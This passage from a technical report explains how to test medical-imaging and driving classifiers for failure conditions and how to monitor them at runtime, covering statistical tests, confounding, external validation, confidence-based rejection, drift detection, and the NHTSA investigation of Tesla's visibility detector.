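$$0.10\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{100}+\frac{0.1\times0.9}{400}}=0.10\pm0.084$$

or about 2 to 18 points. The condition probably raises the miss rate, but by an amount that could be trivial or serious.

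A team needs about 200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%. If the errors are missed diagnoses, every case must be a patient who has the disease. If 5% of portable X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding 200 such cases takes about 4,000 portable X-rays.

A result may fail to reach statistical significance only because the test was too small. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore reported how large a difference had to be to count as significant. In one hospital, the typical gap in AUC between race groups was 0.060, but only a gap above about 0.082 would have been significant, so the result can't rule out a gap of 0.06.

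Misses and false alarms need separate comparisons. Among patients under 40 in that hospital, the typical model raised a false alarm on 13% of X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% from White patients. But it also caught fewer findings in Hispanic or Latino patients, 50% compared with 70% in White patients. A team that tested only false alarms would have concluded that the models worked better for Hispanic or Latino patients. This pattern arises when a model gives one group lower scores overall. Using a separate threshold for each group might correct it without retraining, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this.

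### Testing many candidates at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for about one in 20 harmless conditions, so a team that tests 200 harmless conditions should expect about ten false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 200 candidates, a result is significant only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, is below 0.00025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests below 5%. Bissoto and colleagues used this correction and still found that sensitivity in 7 of their 15 groups differed significantly from sensitivity in all other patients.

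The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported conditions. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\times0.05$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. If the 20th smallest of 200 p-values is 0.004, it passes, because its limit is 0.005 (0.05 × 20/200). The team can report at least those 20 conditions and expect about one of them to be a false positive. Under the Bonferroni correction, the team would keep only conditions with p-values below 0.00025.

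Stricter tests need more data. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% takes about 500 cases per group with a p-value threshold of 0.00025, compared with about 200 with a threshold of 0.05. A team can reduce the number of cases it needs by screening all 200 candidate conditions on old data and testing only the five most worrying on fresh data. Each of the five then needs a p-value below 0.01, which takes about 290 cases per group. The other 195 conditions remain untested, so the team should choose the five by how much harm they could cause as well as by their error rates.

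### Whether people describe error slices correctly

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slice discovery helps people correctly describe the conditions under which a model fails. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and studied the aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli it missed. For each object, they produced four slices with Domino, four with a similar clustering method called PlaneSpot, and four by sampling misses at random.

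The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, one at a time, without knowing which method had produced them. A slice was a set of up to 20 photographs with the network's errors marked. For each slice, participants described a group on which the network might do badly, selected the photographs that fitted the description, and rated how hard the description was to write.

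This produced 180 hypotheses. To test each one, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs by how well they matched the description, then confirmed up to 40 matches by eye using a written labelling guide. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the object. They found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136 to test.

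| Source of the slice | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Descriptions fitted significantly more of the photographs when either algorithm had selected them than when they were randomly chosen errors. Only Domino led to a statistically significant increase in correct hypotheses over the random errors, and more than a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were still wrong.

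Hypotheses that described most of the photographs in a slice were no more likely to be correct than hypotheses overall. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot. Because the algorithm selects a slice for its errors, the slice could contain 18 missed giraffes standing behind trees even if the network detects most giraffes that stand behind trees.

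The three participants who described each slice also often disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and each gave a different description for 30%. A safety team can therefore have several people describe each slice, then test every description.

The study has some weaknesses as a test of correctness. With 40 photographs, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so some hypotheses probably fell on the wrong side of the 20-point line. Such mistakes would also make any real link between fit and correctness look weaker. CLIP ranks the most obvious matches highest, so the photographs chosen for a snow hypothesis may show mostly heavy snow, where a network may do worse than in the light snow that the description also covers. The 44 untested hypotheses remain candidates, and they matter because a condition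 with few matching photographs may be rare and dangerous.

### Separating association from cause

Even a large, well-measured difference in error rate may have a cause other than the suspected condition. Hospitals usually take portable X-rays from front to back, with the patient in bed. The heart looks larger on these films than on standard ones, which are taken from back to front. In Bissoto and colleagues' data, the classifier detected 59% of enlarged hearts on back-to-front films but only 46% on front-to-back ones. The magnification could explain the difference, but patients who can't leave their beds are also sicker, and fluid in their lungs may hide the edge of the heart.

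A property that goes with the suspected condition and also affects the error rate is called a confounder. Suppose a model misses 30% of findings in severely ill patients and 10% in others, whichever machine took the film:

| Patients | Portable machine | Fixed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 120 of 400 missed (30%) | 30 of 100 missed (30%) |
| Others | 10 of 100 missed (10%) | 40 of 400 missed (10%) |
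| All | 130 of 500 missed (26%) | 70 of 500 missed (14%) |

The miss rate is nearly twice as high on portable films as on other films, but the machine itself has no effect. A hospital that bought new portable machines would therefore have the same miss rate.

Comparing patients who are alike in other respects reveals the confounder. In the table, the difference disappears when severely ill patients are compared only with each other, and likewise for the others. Lotfinia and colleagues found a real case when they compared false alarm rates across types of health insurance. Within hospitals, the rates differed significantly in 116 of 117 models. But 81% of the films from patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, were of people aged 60 or over, compared with about 30% for the other types. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, only 18 models still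 showed a significant difference. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group fell from 8.9 to 6.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 5.4 points in groups that small.

Matching makes groups smaller, so a difference can lose statistical significance without shrinking. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all hospitals, the AUC differed significantly between race groups in 40 of the 117 models, but no model showed a significant difference within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. In one hospital, the typical difference had fallen to about the level expected by chance. In the other, it was as large as in the pooled data (0.060 against 0.059), but the smaller groups made it harder to distinguish from chance. Pooling hospitals therefore explains the loss of significance better in the first hospital than in the second.

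Matching can only control for properties that someone recorded. If the hospital has no measure of how ill its patients are, errors due to severe illness will still appear to come from the portable machine. Matching on too much can also hide a real effect. If portable machines cause errors by producing blurred films, they would appear harmless in a comparison of equally blurred films.

### Changing only the condition

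The most direct test is to change the suspected condition and keep the patient or scene the same. A team can photograph the same skin lesion before and after a doctor marks it with ink, or drive towards the same mannequin with and without reflective strips. Because each case is compared with itself, differences between patients or scenes can't explain the result.

Suppose a team adds the suspected condition to 400 images, and the classifier goes from right to wrong on 30 of them and from wrong to right on 10. The error rate has risen by 20/400, or 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8 points. Only the 40 images that changed between right and wrong give evidence about the direction of the effect, so a test with few such changes is weak however many images it includes.

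Hospitals can't X-ray a very ill patient on every machine, so researchers often have to use an image generator to make the changed versions of a medical image. Stammel and colleagues edited chest X-rays to change the patient's recorded sex as well as the scanner. When they changed only sex, the edited images correctly predicted whether performance on real patients of the other sex would rise or fall in 83% of cases, and when they changed both, the predicted direction was correct in every case.

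An edit can also change more than the team intended. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) shows earlier methods that altered a patient's apparent age or race when prompted only to add fluid to the lungs, and *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can move a support device. The generator can also introduce confounding. If nearly all portable films in its training data show very ill patients, it may draw sicker lungs when prompted for a portable film. Stammel and colleagues assumed that scanner and sex were unrelated to each other, which a team would have to check in its own data.

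A matched comparison of real films estimates how much more often the model fails on portable films than on other films of similar patients, including any effect of the machine that a generator can't reproduce. Editing shows whether the look of a portable film changes the model's answer for the same patient. If the difference remains after matching but editing has no effect, the patients probably differ in some way nobody recorded, or the edit left out whatever causes the extra errors.

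Retraining can provide some further evidence that a condition causes errors. Bissoto and colleagues noticed that many images in one poorly classified group showed pacemakers. They retrained the model to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on images with known pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is consistent with pacemakers misleading the model, but there were only 200 such images, so the improvement could be chance.

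### Other hospitals as a test of unlisted conditions

All these tests require someone to have thought of the condition. External validation, which means testing a system on data from a place that was not involved in its development, can reveal the effect of conditions that nobody listed.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and measured the AUC on new patients:

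| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on Mount Sinai films had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients there but 0.717 at NIH. The network trained on films from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set. Within each hospital, though, it did only about as well as the network trained on that hospital's films alone, and its AUC in Indiana was 0.815.

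The pooled figure was high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking the films by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could learn to do this, since a separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of films from both.

Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing only the prevalence of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH. When it was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

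Data from a single hospital can contain similar misleading cues. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department, and another network could tell portable films from the two settings apart without error. The researchers later learned that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed. An expert asked to list failure conditions would have been unlikely to think of these differences.

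The Indiana results are less certain than the others because only 39 of its 3,807 films showed pneumonia. The network trained at NIH appeared to do about as well in Indiana as at NIH, but its true AUC there could have been from 0.64 to 0.81. Mount Sinai's labels also included pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility, so some of the differences between hospitals may come from the labels.

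Testing a classifier on new data from the same institution can be enough to reveal a drop in performance. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known external validation of a deployed medical model involves patient records, not images. Epic, a US maker of hospital software, sells a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, at a time when hundreds of hospitals were using it.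 The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team explained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. An external validation therefore has to use the definition that matters for patients, and a drop in performance may reflect the change of definition as well as the change of hospital. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs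 from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of this first version.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version outperformed the old one in all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients or get far more alerts. Even at each system's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

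Differences in the model's performance between systems suggest new conditions to test. The model did better in systems where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived, and Wong and colleagues think it is worse at predicting sepsis that begins during a hospital stay. They did not test this by comparing the two groups of patients within each system. The systems also differed in how complex their cases were, which could also explain the difference in performance.

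The model was also known in advance to give unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so at most about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients had a usable warning before sepsis set in.

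## Detecting likely failures while the system runs

Even careful testing misses some of the conditions under which a classifier fails, and the known ones will still occur after deployment. Hospitals and carmakers can therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the classifier as it runs and warns someone, rejects the output or hands over control when a failure seems likely.

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, call such a monitor a safety wrapper. It withholds some of the classifier's wrong answers rather than correcting them. The rest of the system can handle a missing answer more easily, because a program can detect a missing answer but not a wrong one.

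### What a monitor gains and what it costs

Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 images and gets 500 of them wrong. A monitor rejects 1,000 of its outputs, including 400 of the errors.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,900 | 100 | 9,000 |
| Rejected | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, and the selective error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong:

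$$\text{coverage}=\frac{9{,}000}{10{,}000}=90\%,\qquad \text{selective error rate}=\frac{100}{9{,}000}\approx1.1\%$$

The monitor rejects 400 errors and 600 correct outputs, which lowers the error rate among the remaining outputs from 5% to 1.1%. Rejecting 1,000 outputs at random would catch about 50 errors and leave the error rate at about 5%.

Someone still has to read the rejected images. If a radiologist reads all 1,000 and gets 5% wrong, the 50 extra errors raise the hospital's total from 100 to 150 in 10,000 images. The true number may be higher, because monitors tend to reject difficult images, which the radiologist may also find difficult.

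Most monitors compute a score for each image, and someone chooses the cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and usually the selective error rate too. A selective error rate therefore means little without the coverage, since almost any monitor can look good if it rejects half the images.

These figures can also hide a failure condition, just as average accuracy can. Take the earlier example of 300 patients in an unusual position, with errors on 120 of their scans. If the classifier is confident in most of those wrong answers, the monitor rejects few of them:

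| | Scans | Errors | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual position | 300 | 120 | 250 | 90 | 36% |
| All other scans | 9,700 | 380 | 8,750 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% |

The totals are the same as before, but the monitor lowers the error rate for patients in the unusual position only from 40% to 36%. Nine in ten of the remaining errors are on their scans. A hospital should therefore ask for the coverage and selective error rate under each known failure condition. A stricter cut-off may not solve the problem. If the classifier is more confident in these wrong answers than in most of its right ones, the monitor would have to reject most of the right ones to catch the errors.

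### Signals from a single image

The simplest signal is the classifier's own probability. A network computes a raw score *z* for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax function converts raw scores of 4 for "benign" and 1 for "malignant" into a 95% probability of "benign". The monitor rejects the image if the highest probability is too low. This catches many errors on images that fall between two classes, such as one of a lesion with both benign and malignant features.

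Checking the network's confidence works less well on images unlike any in the training data. In many networks, the raw scores change linearly over large regions, so the gap between them can keep growing as an image gets further from the training data. If the scores double from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2, the probability of "benign" rises from about 95% to 99.8%, although the network has less basis for its answer. Zoppi and colleagues warn that such networks are almost always highly confident far from their training data.

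Good calibration doesn't ensure that a classifier's scores help identify its errors. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a probability of 90%. A classifier that gives every image a probability of 90% and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish its errors from its correct answers. Bungert and colleagues make the same point. A vendor's calibration results are therefore not evidence that a monitor based on the probabilities will work.

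A monitor can also compare the answers of several models. Developers can train a separate checker or use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off. Widely varying answers suggest that the training data did not determine how to classify the image.

Disagreement between models reveals fewer errors when the models tend to make the same ones. With two classes, a second model that repeats 60% of the classifier's errors will disagree with only the other 40%. Networks trained on the same chest X-rays may all have learned to associate drains with pneumothorax, and would then agree that a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain is healthy.

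A monitor can detect unfamiliar images more directly by measuring how far they are from the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on frontal chest films will rebuild a side view badly, and the monitor treats a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image as a warning. Another method finds the most similar known images and checks whether the classifier gives them the same label as the new image.

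A monitor that measures how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images can flag a new scanner or an unexpected view, but it also flags harmless novelties, such as a new style of printed marker. It misses errors on images that resemble the training images. For example, it would not flag the malignant lesions that Bungert and colleagues found deep inside the cluster of benign ones, because they lay close to many training images.

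Zoppi and colleagues combined nine such measures in a wrapper called SPROUT. They report that it caught a large share of the errors in all their tests, and every error in some. SPROUT needs only the classifier's answers and probabilities, which suits a hospital that has bought a finished product. But six of the nine measures must be set up with training data, which the hospital probably doesn't have. Unless it can use its own images, it can apply only the highest probability, the agreement of neighbouring images, and entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. With only two classes, entropy ranks images in the same order as the highest probability, so the hospital then has only two distinct signals.

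### The silent-failure benchmark

In 2023, Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on four biomedical tasks. The scores included the highest softmax probability, entropy, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout, and scores that a network learns during training. They created distribution shifts by leaving some hospitals, laboratory batches or types of lesion out of the training data, and by adding blur, noise, distortion and brightness changes to the test images.

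They judged each score by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, one sorts the *n* test images from most to least confident and averages the selective error rate over every possible cut-off:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{errors among the }k\text{ most confident}}{k}$$

Suppose a classifier gets one of four images wrong. If it is least confident about that image, the selective error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 6%. If it is most confident about that image, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 52%. The classifier's accuracy is 75% in both cases.

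The first number in each table cell is the AURC, in percent, for the highest softmax probability. The second is the AURC for whichever of the nine scores did best in that cell.

| Images | No shift | Altered images | New hospital or batch | New type of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 / 14.4 | 18.6 / 17.9 | 23.1 / 22.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 49.3 / 45.5 |
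| Cells under a microscope | 13.3 / 7.5 | 55.6 / 54.3 | 32.4 / 31.8 | – |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 / 4.0 | 8.2 / 7.1 | – | 12.1 / 11.5 |

The skin-lesion result is the most worrying. The classifier and its confidence score performed almost perfectly on familiar types of lesion and well on data from new hospitals. On types of lesion missing from the training data, the AURC was 49.3%, close to the 50% or so expected from random diagnoses with random confidence scores. The new benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant ones in the training data, so the network probably failed to detect that they were new. A hospital that tested this system only on common lesions would not have found the problem.

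The more elaborate scores helped most when there was no shift. On the cell images, the best one cut the AURC from 13.3% to 7.5%, but on altered images only from 55.6% to 54.3%. Even these figures overstate the gain a hospital could expect, because it can't know in advance which score will do best. No score consistently beat the softmax probability across the tests, though a version of Monte Carlo dropout did best overall by a small margin.

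A score could also help under one condition and do harm under a similar one. On chest X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout made the results worse when the researchers darkened the images and better when they brightened them. One learned score beat all the others when the new skin images came from a cancer centre in New York, but did poorly when they came from a hospital in Barcelona. A monitor that works at one hospital therefore needs to be tested again before another hospital uses it.

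If a confidence score is useless, the AURC equals the classifier's overall error rate, so a high AURC can come from a poor classifier, a poor confidence score or both. The rise from 15.3% to 23.1% on X-rays from a new hospital doesn't show which of them got worse. A buyer would learn more from the selective error rate at the coverage it intends to use. Some apparent silent failures may also be wrong labels in the test data, as Bungert and colleagues suspect of one lesion deep inside the benign cluster. Still, they found substantial rates of silent failure in three of the four tasks and concluded that none of the scores made the classifiers reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

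### Drift over a batch

A change in a scanner's settings may be too slight to notice in one image but obvious across a hundred. SafeML, a family of monitoring methods, compares recent images with the training data as a group. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Safer Skin Lesion Classification with Global Class Activation Probability Map Evaluation*, explain that it uses the cumulative distribution *F(x)*, the share of images for which some measurement is at most *x*. One common way to compare two such distributions is to take the largest gap between them:

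$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{training}}(x)-F_{\text{recent}}(x)\right|$$

Suppose 20% of the training images have a brightness of 80 or less, compared with 55% of the last 100 images from the clinic. *D* is then at least 0.35. With a large training set and a batch of 100, chance alone would produce a *D* above about 0.14 only 5% of the time, so the monitor would raise an alarm without using any of the diagnoses.

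This approach works poorly for rare conditions. If a condition affects 3% of images and the rest are unchanged, it can shift the distribution by at most 0.03, even if the affected images are completely different from the others. Distinguishing a shift that small from chance takes a batch of about 2,000 images. A clinic that takes 50 images a day would wait 40 days for the alarm, and by then it would have imaged about 60 patients with the condition.

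Drift can also occur without failure. A hospital that starts screening younger patients will see a shift in many measurements, but the classifier may be just as accurate on the new films. The classifier can also fail without the monitor detecting drift. For example, a monitor that tracks brightness won't detect that fewer patients have chest drains. SafeML's users therefore have to choose measurements that would change under the conditions they are worried about. A later version helps by measuring features inside the network.

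### Unusual heatmaps as a warning

A monitor can use heatmaps while the system runs without anyone looking at them. ThirdEye, a monitor for self-driving systems, turns heatmaps into a confidence score, assuming that an unusual heatmap means unusual driving conditions. It might detect that low sun has shifted the network's response away from the road. Heatmaps provide less evidence of a failure when the network responds to the usual part of the scene but interprets it incorrectly.

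Paxton and colleagues combined heatmaps with SafeML to detect suspect classifications of skin lesions. They computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for every class, whereas most tools show only the heatmap for the predicted class, and assigned each pixel to the class with the strongest response. They then measured how much of the lesion, and how much of the surrounding skin, the network responded to. They treated a prediction as suspect if these measures fell outside the range they had established during development.

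In a test of the monitor, two networks classified images, some of them blurred, into three possible diagnoses. Inside the accepted range, a small convolutional network called MobileNet was right about 80% of the time and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, about 70%. Outside the range, where the monitor rejected outputs, accuracy fell to about 30%, no better than picking a diagnosis at random. But 20–30% of the accepted outputs were also wrong, which is far too many for an app that people use without a doctor.

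The accepted range also did better than accepting every prediction with a probability above 50%. That is a weak baseline, because a 50% cut-off rejects very few predictions when there are only three classes. A fairer test would compare the two monitors at the same coverage.

How well the signal predicted accuracy also depended on the network. For MobileNet, the share of the lesion that the network responded to correlated with accuracy at 0.48 on one dataset and 0.69 on the other. For the vision transformer, the correlations were 0.35 and −0.12, so the signal was useless on the second dataset. Paxton and colleagues also show a lesion that the network misclassified even though the heatmap was centred on it and would probably have reassured a doctor.

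### Tesla's degradation detector

If a team already knows a failure condition, it can train a second classifier to recognise that condition and act whenever it appears. This works however confident the first classifier is. In the 300-patient example, a program that recognised the unusual position could send all their scans to a radiologist. But the second classifier will have its own misses, false alarms and failure conditions, and it can only recognise conditions its developers have examples of.

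Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) includes a monitor of this kind. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. According to NHTSA, Tesla also developed a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Four crash reports prompted the agency to open a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. By March 2026, it had counted nine crashes and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency has to take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

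Tesla's responses to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, again with no warning or a late one. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same poor visibility had caused failures in both the program that detects vehicles and the one that checks whether the cameras' view is clear.

The one fatal crash among the nine happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it had concerns about both the original and the updated monitor.

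Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes. The count may be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying all relevant crashes consistently. The number of miles driven in poor visibility is also missing. In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage with FSD switched on, but that total will include miles driven in clear weather. To calculate the crash rate in fog, the agency would need the mileage in fog, which a monitor can't provide if it fails to recognise fog.

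Much of the information requested in the letter is what a buyer would need to evaluate any monitor. Tesla has to state how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training and test data contain, how often the monitor gave true and false positives and negatives, and where the company set the cut-off. When asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, Tesla can name ones it has tested but cannot list those it never thought of.

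Tesla also said, on an earnings call in April 2025, that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If the technique works, it is better than a warning, because the car could keep detecting vehicles. NHTSA wants the test results and an assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash. The technique would not obviously help in fog or dust, which block the view instead of flooding the camera with light.

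Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early December, there was no public sign of a reply, a recall or an end to the investigation. The agency has described concerns but has not concluded that the cars are defective.

### Warning in time

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late. Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* and can brake at a rate *a*. If the monitor needs *t<sub>m</sub>* seconds to recognise the condition and warn the driver, and the driver needs *t<sub>d</sub>* seconds to react, the distance the car needs to stop is

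$$d=v\,(t_m+t_d)+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 105 metres before the brakes come on if the monitor takes one second to issue a warning and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 64 metres, for a total of 169. If the driver can see only 100 metres through fog, a warning issued when a stopped car comes into view is too late to prevent a crash. Under the same assumptions, the car could travel at no more than about 73 km/h and still stop within 100 metres. It therefore has to slow down when the fog begins, before an obstacle appears.

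Developers should set a deadline for warnings and count any later warning as a miss, because a simple count of hits and misses would treat a warning half a second before impact as a success. NHTSA asks Tesla for the intervals that such a test would need, including the time from when the obstruction comes into view until the system detects it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert until the system switches itself off. For each crash, the agency also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

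Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms, because they rely on weaker evidence. False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose visibility is poor for 1% of driving time, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the minutes with poor visibility and 5% of the others. In 10,000 minutes, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Drivers will learn to ignore the alarms if about 85% of them are false.

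In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less intrusive by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. Without the chime, a driver who is looking away from the screen can miss the alert. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and whether it studied how they affect drivers' ability to recognise the alert and respond.

False alarms are a greater problem if the car brakes in response. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), NHTSA spent four years investigating Teslas that slowed down for no apparent reason, then closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard. On the same day, it sent Tesla the letter about poor visibility, asking what Tesla did to reduce false braking in such conditions and whether the changes led to more misses. The closed case suggests that a carmaker should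 measure the harm from unnecessary braking before accepting more missed hazards to avoid it. It doesn't prove that a more sensitive visibility monitor would be safe, because the two investigations are about different faults.

### A safe fallback

The benefit of rejecting an output depends on what happens next. A hospital can leave the image to a radiologist, who would have read it anyway. A car at speed can't wait for someone to check the output, and switching the system off is dangerous if nobody is ready to drive.

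NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. Its letter lists public statements that could encourage such misunderstandings, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". If such statements lead a driver to relax and take five seconds to react instead of 2.5, the car in the example travels another 75 metres before it brakes.

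The fallback should also keep working under the condition that triggered it. Fog and low sun can impair the driver's view as well as the cameras'. Radar is much less affected, so it is a better check on a camera in those conditions. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a system that relies on cameras alone. If a car has only cameras, slowing down early is safer because it gives the cameras and the driver more time.

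Hospitals can also choose the wrong fallback when a monitor rejects an output. Many use classifiers to move urgent films to the front of the radiologist's queue. If a film loses its priority because the monitor rejected the output, a patient with a large pneumothorax may wait for hours behind routine cases. The software should mark such a film as unread by the classifier, and the hospital should decide in advance how soon someone must look at it. The hospital also needs enough staff to meet that deadline if a faulty scanner causes the monitor to reject every film the scanner takes.

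When the monitor in a home skin-cancer app rejects a photograph, the obvious fallback is to advise the user to see a doctor. Paxton and colleagues point out that these apps are spreading especially where medical care is scarce and waiting times are long. Many users whose photographs are rejected will therefore be unable to see a doctor soon, and some may keep taking new photographs until the app accepts one. Each attempt adds to the chance that the monitor will fail to catch a wrong answer, so the app should record the first rejection and repeat its advice even if a later photograph passes.

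## Recording failure conditions, limiting use and watching the field

A monitor can send a film to a radiologist only if the hospital has decided which films need review and who will review them. The people who decide this are rarely the ones who tested the classifier, and both groups may have changed jobs by the time the software changes, so each failure condition needs a written record.

### The condition record

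The record below belongs to an imaginary hospital whose classifier moves films with a suspected pneumothorax to the front of the reading queue. It combines the definition of a rotated film with the test results from the earlier examples.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Frontal chest film on which the inner end of one collarbone lies at least twice as far from the middle of the spine as the other |
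| Evidence | Films of 500 patients with a pneumothorax, none used in training or to find the condition; model version 3.1; cause unknown |
| Error rate | Missed 20 of 100 on rotated films (20%, 95% interval 13–29%) and 40 of 400 on others (10%, interval 7–13%) |
| Exposure | 15% of 30,000 chest films a year; 2% of these show a pneumothorax |
| Consequence | About 18 misses a year on rotated films; each patient waits in the routine queue, possibly for hours |
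| Response | Radiographer marks rotated films; a radiologist reads them within an hour, whatever the classifier's output |
| Owner | Head of chest radiology, who reviews the entry every year and after any change to the model or the X-ray machines |

The number of misses follows from the other entries:

$$30{,}000\times0.15\times0.02\times0.20=18$$

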